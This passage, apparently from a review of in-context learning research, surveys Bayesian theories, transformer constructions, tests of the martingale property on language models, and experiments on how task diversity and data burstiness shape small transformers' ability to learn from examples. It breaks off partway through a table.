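Families of sources with more structure make it easier to distinguish a trained predictor from a histogram. If every source is a bell curve, a draw in bin 40 also makes bins 39 and 41 more likely. A predictor trained on bell curves can use this, so it should predict clearly better while data are scarce than a histogram, which raises its forecast only for the bin where the draw landed. The result of comparing a language model with a histogram therefore depends heavily on which sources the experimenters choose.

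### Text as a mixture of hidden tasks

In 2021, Xie and colleagues applied this reasoning to language. On their account, each document has a hidden concept that shapes all of its text, so a model has to infer the concept to predict what comes later. The examples in a few-shot prompt also share a concept, so the same inference can identify the task. They proved a version of this for an artificial language made from a mixture of hidden Markov models, one for each task. These models generate text from a chain of unobserved states. According to Wies and colleagues, the proof assumes that pretraining has captured the mixture perfectly and covers only the limit of infinitely many examples.

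A theorem by Wies and colleagues removes both restrictions. It guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the model's error rate is within ε of the lowest possible. The number of prompt examples required grows only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. The proof uses the ratio of the prompt's probability under the true task to its probability under each rival task. Because the examples are independent, their ratios multiply. If an example is typically twice as probable under the true task as under its closest rival, ten examples give a ratio of about 1,000 to 1. The rivals' weights therefore shrink exponentially as examples are added, and the model's forecast approaches that of the true task.

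The argument relies on three assumptions. Within a task, text before and after a line break must be nearly independent, so that the evidence from separate examples multiplies. Every token must have some minimum probability in every context, because a prompt joins examples in ways that natural text does not, and a single token with zero probability would give the whole prompt zero probability. Every task must also have some minimum share of the pretraining mixture, so that examples can overcome a low starting weight. This last assumption limits the theorem to a finite number of tasks. If each has a share of at least 1%, for example, there can be no more than 100.

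The theorem also requires the KL divergence between tasks to exceed the logarithm of one over the minimum token probability. Two tasks with identical inputs that differ only in a one-token label can never meet this requirement, because no label's probability falls below the minimum. So the theorem doesn't cover a choice between ordinary sentiment labels and the same labels swapped. The inputs have to reveal the task, which helps explain why the guarantee still holds when someone randomly flips the labels in the prompt. Experiments with real models have since tested how random flipping affects performance.

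### What a transformer can compute from its context

None of this explains how a network could produce such forecasts. GPT-3 and most later language models are transformers, which are networks made of stacked layers. In each layer, an attention step combines information from different positions in the context, and another step processes each position separately.

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, constructed weights that make a transformer run standard statistical methods on the input-output pairs in its context. These include least squares, which fits a line to data, and logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no labels. The main component is an attention layer that carries out one step of gradient descent, the method of gradually reducing error that is also used to train networks. The transformer's activations hold the coefficients of a small model.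 The layer computes that model's errors on the examples and adjusts the coefficients, while the transformer's own weights stay fixed. A network with *L* + 1 layers can approximate *L* such steps, and for well-behaved problems the approximation error grows only in proportion to *L*.

A single transformer can also choose between methods. Ridge regression fits a line but penalises large coefficients, and the best penalty depends on how noisy the data are. With *d* input variables, *N* examples and noise variance σ², it is *d*σ²/*N*. If some tasks are noisier than others, no single penalty suits them all. The construction by Bai and colleagues fits *K* ridge regressions with different penalties to some of the examples and favours the ones that do best on the rest. They proved that its expected error exceeds the Bayes-optimal error by at most order (log *K* / *N*)^(1/3). Another of their constructions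 checks the labels first, then uses logistic regression if they are all 0 or 1 and usually least squares otherwise.

In the ridge example, two different procedures lead to nearly the same predictions, so near-optimal forecasts aren't enough to show how a network made them. The exact Bayesian solution averages several ridge regressions, with weights that depend on the data in a complicated way. The other procedure checks candidates against held-out examples. This second procedure combines task location with task learning, because the network chooses from a fixed set of methods and then uses the chosen method to estimate coefficients that aren't stored in its parameters.

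Wu, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Why In-Context Learning Models Are Good Few-Shot Learners?*, proved a broader result for classification. They considered three established kinds of meta-learner:

- Gradient-based learners adjust a model by gradient descent on the examples.
- Metric-based learners compare a new item with the examples, or with a typical member of each class.
- Amortization-based learners compress the examples into a summary and feed it to a prediction network.

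For any learner of these kinds, some transformer with a finite number of layers computes exactly the same function.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Bai and colleagues bound the extra loss from training on a limited number of tasks, and this bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. But it assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss on those tasks, which isn't guaranteed in practice. Their transformers also use a slightly non-standard attention formula.

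Wu and colleagues doubt that trained transformers choose from a set of methods. They trained one on a mixture of three types of task, each with a different best method, and it performed about as well on each type as a specialist. If it were only choosing among those three methods, it should have failed on problems that none of them can solve. They report that it could handle a type absent from training, in which the label depends on an item's distance from the origin. In their view, training fits one rule to the whole mixture, which makes the rule more flexible than choosing among separate methods but also sensitive to changes in the data.

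### Testing the Bayesian account on language models

The order of a series of coin flips carries no information about the coin, and statisticians call such data exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem, any predictor that treats its data as exchangeable makes the same forecasts as some Bayesian model with a hidden quantity, such as the coin's bias. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) turned a consequence of this theorem into a test.

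If a predictor generates the next few flips itself, its forecast should stay the same on average, because those flips contain no new information. This is the martingale property. After one head, the fitted rule for the bag of coins forecasts 0.82. If it then generates a flip, it gets a head 82% of the time and moves to 0.89, and it gets a tail 18% of the time and moves to 0.5. The average is still 0.82. The histogram with a pseudo-count of 1 also has the property, since its forecast of 2/3 moves to 3/4 two times in three and to 1/2 otherwise. Passing a test for this property is therefore no evidence of learning to learn, and a network that had learned a fast but slightly inconsistent rule would fail it.

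Falck and colleagues showed several language models 50 coin flips and had them generate 25 or 100 more. They compared the results with a Bayesian reference model, which for this task is that same histogram. Over 25 flips, most of the models stayed within the range expected from the reference; GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 flips, more of them drifted. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property in the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

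Another test measured how much a model's generated continuations varied, which should decrease at a known rate as the model sees more real data. The variation decreased too slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, while the largest GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the reference. Falck and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

The results for long continuations are weaker evidence than those for short ones because errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 22% chance of making at least one error within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues recognised this problem and kept the continuations fairly short. They also suggest that later training to follow instructions may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin flips than the largest GPT-3.

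A more basic limitation is that the theory predicts forecasts suited to the pretraining text, where order matters a great deal, rather than exchangeable forecasts. In the weather example, where each day repeats the last four times out of five, the best forecast after a rainy day is a 0.8 chance of rain tomorrow but 0.68 the day after. These forecasts are optimal for this weather, yet they violate the martingale property. A language model that allows for some pattern in a string of zeros and ones could fail the test for the same reason. The test therefore rules out the claim that these models treat such data as exchangeable, but their forecasts could still be close to optimal for text.

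*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a model can ignore the order of its context and still lack the martingale property. For example, a rule could set the probability of heads five percentage points above the share of heads so far. This rule ignores order, but sampling flips from it and adding them to its context would push its forecast steadily upwards.

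Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that such failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but argue that the size of the error matters more. They measure the error as a model's extra loss over a Bayesian predictor's. Part of this loss comes from sensitivity to the order of the examples, and they measure that part by averaging the model's forecasts over shuffled versions of the same examples. They tested two Qwen2.5 language models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, and mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the forecasts. After 256 examples, the extra loss on coin flips was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. With four possible symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. The forecasts were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies, especially with few examples, when raw frequencies give unseen symbols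 a probability of zero.

These errors are small, but the Bayesian predictor in these tasks is again a histogram with pseudo-counts. After 256 flips, the histogram's average loss is only about 0.003 bits above that of a predictor that knows the coin's bias. The smaller model was much further from the histogram than the histogram was from the true probabilities. The results are good evidence that these models count fairly well, but they provide no evidence that the models do anything a histogram can't.

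Some later work tries to make models more consistent. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) encourages forecasts that don't depend on the order of the data and filters out generated data that would break the Bayesian assumption. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a model's own successive answers, without assuming the data are exchangeable.

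### How the spread of training tasks matters

The fitted coin rule failed on a fair coin because its family gave fair coins no probability. A model trained on a family that includes more unusual tasks should handle surprises better, but that family may also be harder to learn. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) analysed this trade-off by splitting the error into two parts. Task selection error comes from failing to identify the right task from the context. Generalisation error is the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its expected loss on new tasks and sequences.

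Both depend on the tails of the task distribution, meaning how quickly tasks become rarer as they get more extreme. In a heavy-tailed family, extreme tasks are uncommon but not extremely rare. This helps selection because the prior against these tasks is weaker. The bound given earlier limits the extra loss from identifying a task to 10 bits if the task makes up a thousandth of the family, and to 30 bits if it makes up a billionth.

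Heavy tails hurt generalisation because a limited training set contains few extreme tasks, and each can have a large effect on the loss. Azizian and Hasan's main bound shrinks with the square root of the number of training tasks, *N*, and grows with sequence length and with how strongly later data depend on earlier data. It holds with probability 1 − δ if δ is at least *N*e^(−*q*), where *q* describes the tails and is smaller when they are heavier. With 1,000 training tasks and 95% confidence, *q* must be at least about 10. A bell curve always meets this condition, but many heavy-tailed families do not.

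Azizian and Hasan conclude that heavier tails in the task distribution make task selection more robust when the test tasks differ from the training tasks, but worsen generalisation, especially when training data are scarce. They checked these predictions on numerical series, such as random processes that drift back towards an average, where they could set the tails directly.

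## Small models trained from scratch on known task families

*Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) notes that it is often difficult to measure how far a language model's pretraining data and test data overlap. Small networks trained on artificial tasks avoid this problem. As in the bandit experiments, the experimenters know which tasks are new to the network and can often calculate the best possible predictions.

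### Fitting functions that the network has never met

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, asked whether a transformer can learn new functions from examples or only looks up functions it knows from training. Their prompts have this form:

```
x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), …, x_k, f(x_k), x_query
```

Each *x* is a list of 20 random numbers. In the main experiment, the function *f* multiplies each number by its own coefficient and adds up the results. A program draws new coefficients for every prompt, and the network has to predict the value of *f* at the last input. Under the study's definition, a model can learn a class of functions in context if its average error on such prompts is small.

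The transformer had 9.5 million weights, less than a ten-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and it never processed any text. Garg and colleagues trained it to predict the output after every input in the prompt, so training included predictions from few examples as well as many. Training ran for 500,000 steps with 64 prompts each, and each prompt used its own function, for a total of 32 million functions.

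The trained network was compared with least squares and two simpler methods. Nearest neighbours averages the outputs of the few examples whose inputs are closest to the new input. The other method estimates the coefficients by multiplying each input by its output and averaging the results. Errors are scaled so that a method that always answers zero scores 1.

The outputs contain no noise, so 20 examples determine the 20 coefficients exactly, and least squares makes no error with 20 or more. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Its error fell about as fast as that of least squares, and both were far more accurate than the other two methods.

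The network could not reach this accuracy by looking up stored functions. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among the 32 million training functions would give an average error of about 0.2. They also trained a network on only 10,000 functions, where the best match would give an error of about 0.5. That network still did nearly as well as the original. This is task learning in the sense used above, because the coefficients have to come from the prompt even if the weights contain the general form of a linear function.

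The experiment shows improvement with examples, but it can't show that training produced a faster rule than a fixed method. Least squares is the best possible method for this family, just as the histogram was for the Dirichlet family, so a network can at most equal it. Families with more structure leave more room for a trained rule:

| Task family | Examples | Transformer's error | Errors of other methods |
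|---|---|---|---|
| Linear functions with only 3 non-zero coefficients | 10 | 0.09 | Lasso 0.08 |
| Decision trees with four levels of yes-no questions | 100 | 0.12 | XGBoost 0.62, greedy tree-building 0.80 |
| Small neural networks with two layers | 100 | 0.17 | Same kind of network trained on the examples 0.17 |

Garg and colleagues trained a separate transformer for each family. In the first family, least squares would have an average error of 0.5 after ten examples, because determining 20 coefficients takes twice that many. Lasso does better because it favours solutions in which most coefficients are zero. The transformer did almost as well as Lasso, although it received no explicit information that most coefficients were zero.

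With decision trees, the transformer beat two established methods by a wide margin. These trees use only the signs of the inputs, and when Garg and colleagues gave XGBoost the signs directly, its error fell to 0.31, still well above the transformer's. This is good evidence that training can produce a rule that needs fewer examples than a fixed one. But XGBoost is designed for many kinds of data, while the transformer was trained on exactly this kind of tree, so the transformer's advantage resembles that of the fitted coin rule over the histogram.

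Garg and colleagues tested the range of the rule by taking the transformer trained on ordinary linear functions and giving it prompts unlike those in training. In one test, they fixed the sign of each input number across all the examples but not in the query, so the query usually lay far from every example. The error after 40 examples was 0.004, which rules out anything close to nearest neighbours. When they added noise to the outputs, the transformer reproduced a known weakness of least squares, whose error rises sharply when the number of examples is close to the number of coefficients.

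Rescaling the inputs did more damage. Tripling them raised the error after 40 examples from 0.0006 to 0.58, and dividing them by three raised it to 0.30. Least squares would have had no error in either case. Tripling the coefficients raised the network's error only to 0.028. The network had therefore learned something close to linear regression, but only for inputs of roughly the size it was trained on.

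The transformer trained on small neural networks could also learn linear functions, which it had not been trained on. Its error on them was 0.34 after 20 examples and 0.01 after 100. The error fell much more slowly than with least squares, but about as fast as when a small neural network was trained on the same examples.

### Coins that change without warning

Each of these prompts uses one function throughout, whereas a document can change topic without marking the change. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, studied a simple version of this problem in which the network receives only the heads and tails from a coin that is sometimes swapped for another during the sequence.

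A histogram predicts poorly after such swaps. Suppose 100 flips of the first coin give 90 heads, and then 20 flips of the second give 2. With a pseudo-count of 1/2, a histogram of all 120 flips gives heads a probability of 0.76, while a histogram of only the last 20 gives 0.12. Because the time of the swap is unknown, the best forecast averages over all possible times, giving more weight to those that fit the flips better.

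For some patterns of swaps, an efficient algorithm can calculate this average exactly. Partition tree weighting (PTW) does so for sequences that have a swap at the midpoint with probability 1/2. If that swap occurs, each half has a swap at its own midpoint with the same probability, and so on. In a sequence of 256 flips, a swap can occur after flip 64 only if one also occurs after flip 128. A second algorithm, LIN, allows for every possible arrangement of swaps.

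Genewein and colleagues trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network on sequences of 256 flips. They measured how much each network's prediction loss exceeded that of a forecaster who knew every coin and every swap. On new sequences from the training family, the best training run of each type came close to the optimal algorithm, except that the simplest recurrent network did slightly worse on the PTW pattern. On the LIN pattern, every run matched the algorithm almost exactly. When the swaps came at regular intervals, the networks learned when to expect them and did as well as a histogram reset at each swap.

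These networks had evidently learned a near-optimal rule for their task family. They estimated each coin's bias and also used regularities in the timing of the swaps, which they could only have learned from earlier sequences.

The rules were less reliable outside the task family. Genewein and colleagues tested the PTW-trained networks on swaps with a different distribution of intervals. The networks did slightly better than the PTW algorithm, but those that had matched PTW most closely in the first test tended to lose more of their accuracy. On sequences of up to 4,096 flips, 16 times the training length, performance declined but did not collapse.

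### How many training tasks a general rule requires

A network that falls short of the optimum for its training family can thus do better on other tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect of this kind in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Their tasks were linear functions with eight coefficients and noisy outputs, and each prompt contained up to 16 examples. Before training, they drew a fixed list of *M* tasks from a bell curve, and every training prompt used one of these tasks. They drew new test tasks from the same bell curve.

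Two reference predictors show what the network might be doing. Both estimate the coefficients *w* and use them to predict the next output:

```
Listed tasks only:  w = Σ_i p_i w_i
                    p_i ∝ exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w_i · x_j)² / 2σ²)

Any task:           w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy
```

Here *w_i* is the *i*-th task on the list, the sum over *j* covers the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The matrix X and the vector y collect the inputs and outputs of the examples. The first predictor is the posterior predictive for the listed tasks, a weighted average that only locates tasks on the list. The second is ridge regression, which estimates the coefficients from the examples without using the list and is optimal when they can take any value from the bell curve.

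The training loss is lowest for the predictor that assumes every task comes from the training list, however long the list is. A perfectly trained network would therefore try to identify which training task it had been given, and would do poorly on new tasks. Networks trained on up to 64 tasks did this. With more training tasks, the networks' predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and with tens of thousands they matched its accuracy on new tasks.

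Raventós and colleagues also added training sequences without adding tasks. When the list of tasks was short, the extra training brought the network closer to the predictor that assumes every task comes from the list. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, it brought the network closer to ridge regression instead. This is surprising because the list-based predictor would have given the network a lower training loss.

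The result might instead be due to insufficient training. To check, Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller network, which had a lower threshold, for four times as long, and its threshold did not change. They point out that their runs were still finite, so the experiment doesn't settle what unlimited training would do. Another possibility is that a network with too many tasks to memorise stores blurred versions of them. To test this, they replaced each listed task in the first predictor with a spread of similar tasks and chose the best amount of spread. The network still did better than this modified predictor on new tasks.

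The list was also too short to cover all possible tasks. At the threshold, the first predictor was still much worse than ridge regression on new tasks. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from about 16,000 tasks at 8 coefficients to about 65,000 at 32, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the whole space grows exponentially with the number of coefficients.

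Adding layers to the smaller network raised the threshold, perhaps because a larger network can memorise more tasks. Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.

The paper calls this behaviour non-Bayesian because it departs from the optimal predictor for the training tasks. But ridge regression is the Bayesian predictor for the bell curve from which those tasks were drawn, so one could also say that the network generalised from the training tasks to that bell curve. This qualifies the claim that the networks solve "fundamentally new tasks", because the test tasks, though new to the network, had the same form as the training tasks and came from the same bell curve. The experiment shows that the networks can generalise to new tasks within a family, which is a weaker achievement than generalising to tasks outside it.

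Experience with earlier tasks can also improve the learning of later ones. A network trained on 32,768 tasks learned a new task from 16 examples better than a network trained on 64 tasks, although both had processed the same number of sequences. The improvement came from changes to the weights during training. None of these experiments tested whether a network with fixed weights learns faster after several tasks in one prompt.

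### Training a general-purpose learner

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to get a rule as broad as the histogram's through training instead of building it into the network. They worked on image classification, starting from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

To make a new task, a program multiplied the pixels of every image by the same random matrix, which destroyed the visible shapes. It then shuffled the labels, so a scrambled 3 might be labeled 7. The network received the scrambled images one at a time, each with the correct label of the previous image, much as in the experiments by Hochreiter and Santoro. Since the labels changed from task to task, the network could only guess at the start of a new task.

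Kirsch and colleagues measured how much accuracy rose between the first and last image of a sequence. They found three kinds of behaviour as the number of training tasks increased:

- With few tasks, the network memorised them. It was accurate from the first image of a familiar task and did not improve.
- With more tasks, it used the examples to identify the task, but improved only on tasks from training.
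- With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it also improved on new tasks, including some made from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images.

A simpler network, trained for comparison, received one image at a time and no examples. The number of tasks it could handle grew in proportion to its size, and it never handled new ones, as one would expect if it had to store all its knowledge of the tasks in its weights.

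The next table gives the accuracy on the hundredth image, after 99 labelled ones. Kirsch and colleagues trained the learned methods only on tasks made from MNIST. KMNIST contains Japanese characters, CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN photographs of house numbers. Each collection has ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
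|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| VSML, a learner with built-in symmetries | 79.0% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 24.1% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary gradient descent on the examples | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% | 10.2% |

The transformer did as well on clothing tasks as one trained on them from the start. It also learned faster from 99 examples than ordinary gradient descent, a general method designed by people. These results suggest that the same network can both learn quickly and handle a wide range of tasks, which the fitted coin rule could not do.

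The range is still narrower than "general-purpose" suggests. In all these collections, images of the same class tend to resemble each other, and multiplying by a random matrix roughly preserves the distances between images. A nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new image the label of the most similar earlier one, would therefore work to some extent on every task without any training. The table doesn't include this rule, so we can't tell from it whether the transformer learned anything better. On photographs, where raw pixels are a poor guide to similarity, the transformer did only a little better than guessing.

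Kirsch and colleagues passed the images through a network that others had trained on a large photograph collection, and scrambled its output instead of the raw pixels. The transformer still trained only on digits, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs after 100 examples rose to about 45%. A broad learning rule can thus use knowledge from earlier training, and the two together did much better here than the rule alone.

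The recurrent network's poor scores seem to come from its limited memory. It has to fit everything it learns from the examples into a hidden state of fixed size, whereas a transformer's memory grows with the length of its context. When Kirsch and colleagues varied the design and size of their networks, the size of this working memory predicted success much better than the number of weights did. That makes sense because a network whose weights don't change has nowhere else to store what it learns about the current task.

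These rules were hard to learn. The loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps, then fell sharply. With many tasks and small batches, some networks were still stuck when training ended. Using one fixed set of labels for part of each batch removed the delay, apparently because the network could memorise something first. Garg and colleagues saw a similar delay with 50 coefficients, where their network made almost no progress in 500,000 steps unless training began with simpler functions.

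### Tasks outside the training family

The experiments with linear functions so far tested models on new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) left part of the task space out of training. They used linear functions with ten coefficients whose squares sum to one, so each task is a point on a sphere. Training tasks came only from a cap around one pole. A cap extending 90° from the pole covers half the sphere, and one extending 180° covers all of it. They trained a transformer for each of 12 cap sizes and tested it with 50 examples per prompt on tasks at every distance from the pole.

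The Bayes-optimal predictor for a cap assigns zero probability to tasks outside it. At best it can choose the nearest task inside, however many examples it receives, just as the fitted coin rule could never settle on a fair coin. Networks trained on caps of 45° or more did better than this, and those trained on caps of about 120° or more did equally well across the whole sphere. With noisy outputs, that threshold was about 135°.

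How impressive this is depends partly on what share of the tasks the training cap contains. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a 120° cap already contains about 94% of all tasks. Every task outside that cap is the exact opposite of one inside, with the sign of each coefficient reversed. But the change still came near 120° in three dimensions, where the cap contains only 75% of the tasks. A 45° cap in ten dimensions contains less than 1% of them, so even the partial success of networks trained on it required real extrapolation.

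Networks trained on small caps were more accurate than least squares on tasks inside their cap when given few examples. With many examples, however, the network trained on the smallest cap, 15°, was less accurate than least squares even on those tasks. As with the two kinds of coin, narrower training made learning faster but less general.

Goddard and colleagues then varied both the number of training tasks and the size of the cap, in 480 networks. With too few tasks, the networks memorised them and did poorly on everything else. With enough tasks from a small cap, they could learn new tasks inside the cap but not outside it. They learned tasks across the whole sphere only when trained on many tasks from a large cap, and adding layers did not change how large it had to be. So what the networks could learn depended on how different the training tasks were from each other, as well as how many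 there were.

Success depends heavily on how the new tasks differ from the old. Goddard and colleagues cite three studies in which transformers largely failed. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz changed the distribution of the inputs, Yadlowsky and colleagues changed the relation between inputs and outputs, and in 2025 Hill and colleagues tested linear functions whose coefficient vectors were orthogonal to all those in training. One likely reason for the failure in Hill's study is that the training tasks never required the network to use certain directions in the input, whereas even a small cap contains tasks that make some use of every direction.

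In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2 model on mathematical functions and found that it struggled with functions of other kinds. It performed similarly to a method that chooses a type of function from training and adjusts it to fit the examples. Among the functions it had learned, the model tended to use the one that gave the lowest error on the new task. Some people take a model's ability to use abstract labels that never appeared in training as evidence that it can learn a new task. In these experiments, that ability appeared only when the test data otherwise resembled the training data.

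This account fits the transformer that Garg and colleagues trained on small neural networks, which learned linear functions about as slowly as a neural network would. It fits Wu and colleagues' classifier less well, because that classifier coped with a type of task unlike any of the three types it was trained on. In both cases, whether the task counts as new depends on how one describes the family. A linear function is nominally outside a family of small neural networks, for example, but such a network can approximate it closely. Lampinen and colleagues therefore want tests of novelty to examine how the new task relates to the training distribution.

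### What these experiments leave open about text

The results refute the strongest sceptical claim, that a transformer with fixed weights can only retrieve tasks it already knows. Garg and colleagues got a model with a standard architecture and standard training to learn tasks, though they say it remains open how much large language models do this. Each of their training prompts consisted entirely of examples from one task, unlike ordinary text. They suggest that models trained explicitly on examples may set an upper limit for models such as GPT-3, which were not trained this way.

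The thresholds can't be carried over to text either. Researchers can count lists of coefficients, but they have no agreed way to divide a large part of the web into tasks. Translating French recipes and translating French contracts could count as one task or two. Raventós and colleagues think a moderate variety of tasks may be enough for language models to learn many tasks unlike their training text. That is possible, but the same model could be above the threshold for one kind of task and below it for another. Relatedly, Goddard and colleagues note that similarity between tasks has a natural measure for linear functions but not in general.

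Text also differs from these task families in ways that affect what a network learns. For example, a rare word tends to appear several times in one passage. And nobody can calculate an optimal predictor for text, like ridge regression or PTW, to compare a network with.

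## Which training data produce in-context learning, and whether it lasts

Garg and colleagues drew a new function for every training prompt, so their network could reduce its loss only by using the examples in the prompt. Ordinary text doesn't force a model to do this, because most words mean the same thing from one document to the next, and a model could store those meanings in its weights. So it isn't obvious why training on text should produce in-context learning.

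Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, proposed that in-context learning arises from the statistics of text. In ordinary supervised training, every class recurs regularly with a fixed label, so the model can slowly learn the label in its weights. In meta-training like that of the Santoro model, labels change with every episode, so the model has to learn them from the context. Text has some of both properties, since common words recur everywhere, but an unusual surname may be absent from thousands of documents and then appear ten times on one page. This clustering, called burstiness, makes the earlier appearances of a rare word useful for predicting the later ones.

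### Image sequences that imitate text

To test the idea, Chan and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of Omniglot characters, followed by an unlabelled query image whose label the network had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training. In a bursty sequence, three of the eight images showed the same character as the query, and another three showed a second character so that the network couldn't succeed by choosing the most frequent label. The remaining sequences contained characters chosen at random.

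In a bursty sequence, a network can get the right answer either by copying the label of a matching image or by recalling the label from its weights. Chan and colleagues used two tests to tell these methods apart. The in-context test uses characters that never appeared in training, with the labels 0 and 1 reassigned for each sequence, so a guess is right half the time. The in-weights test uses characters from training with their original labels, but leaves the query's character out of the context. The chance of guessing correctly on this test is usually 1 in 1,600.

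A higher share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, had the same effect. In-context learning needed both burstiness and a large number of characters.

In-context learning also improved when each character had several possible labels, with one chosen at random for each sequence and used throughout it. More surprisingly, it improved when the images of a character varied more. This variation made the task harder, but it hampered memorizing labels more than copying them from the context.

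These networks learned to classify new characters although nobody had designed the training for that purpose. Chan and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that language models merely draw on examples from their training. The result is good evidence that such training can produce more than stored answers. But a nearest-neighbour rule with a good measure of similarity between characters could also pass the test, as it could with the scrambled images of Kirsch and colleagues.

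Recurrent networks of the same size never did better than chance on the in-context test. The recurrent networks of Hochreiter and of Wang and colleagues had learned in context, but they could not have solved their training tasks from their weights alone.

### Why a skewed distribution allows both kinds of learning

In most of these experiments, networks that learned well in context stored few labels, and those that stored many learned poorly in context. Language models clearly do both well. Chan and colleagues trained a single network to do both by making some characters much more common than others, following a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the character ranked *r* is proportional to 1/*r*^α. A larger α means more skew.

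With an exponent of 0, all 12,800 characters are equally rare, and the network learned only in context. With an exponent of 1, the ten most common characters make up about 29% of appearances, while the one ranked 10,000th appears about once in 100,000. The network memorised the labels of the ten most common characters but not those of the rare ones, and it still learned new characters from context. With an exponent of 2, the top ten make up about 94% of appearances, so a network that has memorised their labels rarely needs the context, and in-context learning declined.

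Word frequencies in natural languages follow a Zipf distribution with an exponent of about 1, which is also the value that worked best in Chan and colleagues' experiments. The match is suggestive, but they note that the best exponent may differ under other training conditions.

### Longer training can remove the ability

These networks trained for 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained similar networks for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. In-context learning appeared and then gradually disappeared, while accuracy on the in-weights test slowly rose. The training loss fell throughout, so a developer could not have detected the disappearance from the loss alone.

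This is odd, because copying the label from the context was enough to solve every training sequence. But the loss also depends on how much probability the network gives the right label. Attention always gives some weight to images that don't match, and Singh and colleagues suspect this makes copying slightly less certain than recalling a well-learned label. If so, training would continue to favour recall even after both methods choose the right answer.

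Adding layers had no consistent effect on the decline of in-context learning. Using more characters slowed the decline, as did a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 1. A penalty on large weights stopped the decline for as long as the experiments ran, but those networks stored few or no labels.

A separate team, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, developed a theory of when each method wins. Their model has two predictors and a gate that chooses between them for each input. One predictor uses only what training has taught it about the query. In the simplest case, it keeps a histogram of the labels each input has had, with a pseudo-count of 1/2. If there are *C* possible labels and the input has appeared *n* times, its extra loss over the best possible forecast is roughly

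```
(C − 1)/2 × ln(n)/n
```

With ten labels, this is about 1.0 after 10 appearances and 0.03 after 1,000. The other predictor copies labels from the context, giving more weight to labels whose inputs resemble the query. Its error has a minimum above zero whenever the context contains irrelevant labels, because the predictor always gives them some weight.

The histogram therefore overtakes copying once an input has appeared often enough, provided its label is fairly predictable. Common inputs reach this point before rare ones, so for a time the model uses its weights for common inputs and its context for rare ones, as in the Zipf experiment. With enough further training, the model switches to its weights for rare inputs too, and in-context learning fades.

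The theory also helps explain why labels that change between sequences favour in-context learning. Suppose a character has its main label 90% of the time and another label 10% of the time. If the label varies independently at each appearance, copying from one example is wrong 18% of the time, while always giving the main label is wrong only 10% of the time. But if the label stays the same within a sequence, copying is never wrong. Names in text often work like this, since "Anna" usually refers to the same person throughout a document but to different people in different documents.

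Experiments on small models mostly supported the theory. On artificial data with five common and five rare classes, in-context learning faded sooner for the common classes. It lasted when the inputs were so noisy that the labels networks stored in their weights stayed unreliable. But with very noisy Omniglot images, it faded even though networks trained to use only their weights never became more accurate than those trained to use context. When every training context included a relevant example, in-context learning lasted for millions of steps on the artificial data and declined on Omniglot without disappearing.

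### How the two strategies compete and cooperate

What replaces in-context learning may still depend on the context. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a transformer with only two layers and two labelled images in each context. Suppose that training always paired character X with label 24 and character Y with label 25. The query is X in each of these tests, and W and Z are other characters:

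| Labelled images in the context | Answer from copying | Answer from the weights | Network after long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| X with 0, Y with 1 | 0 | 24, which is not an option | Close to guessing |
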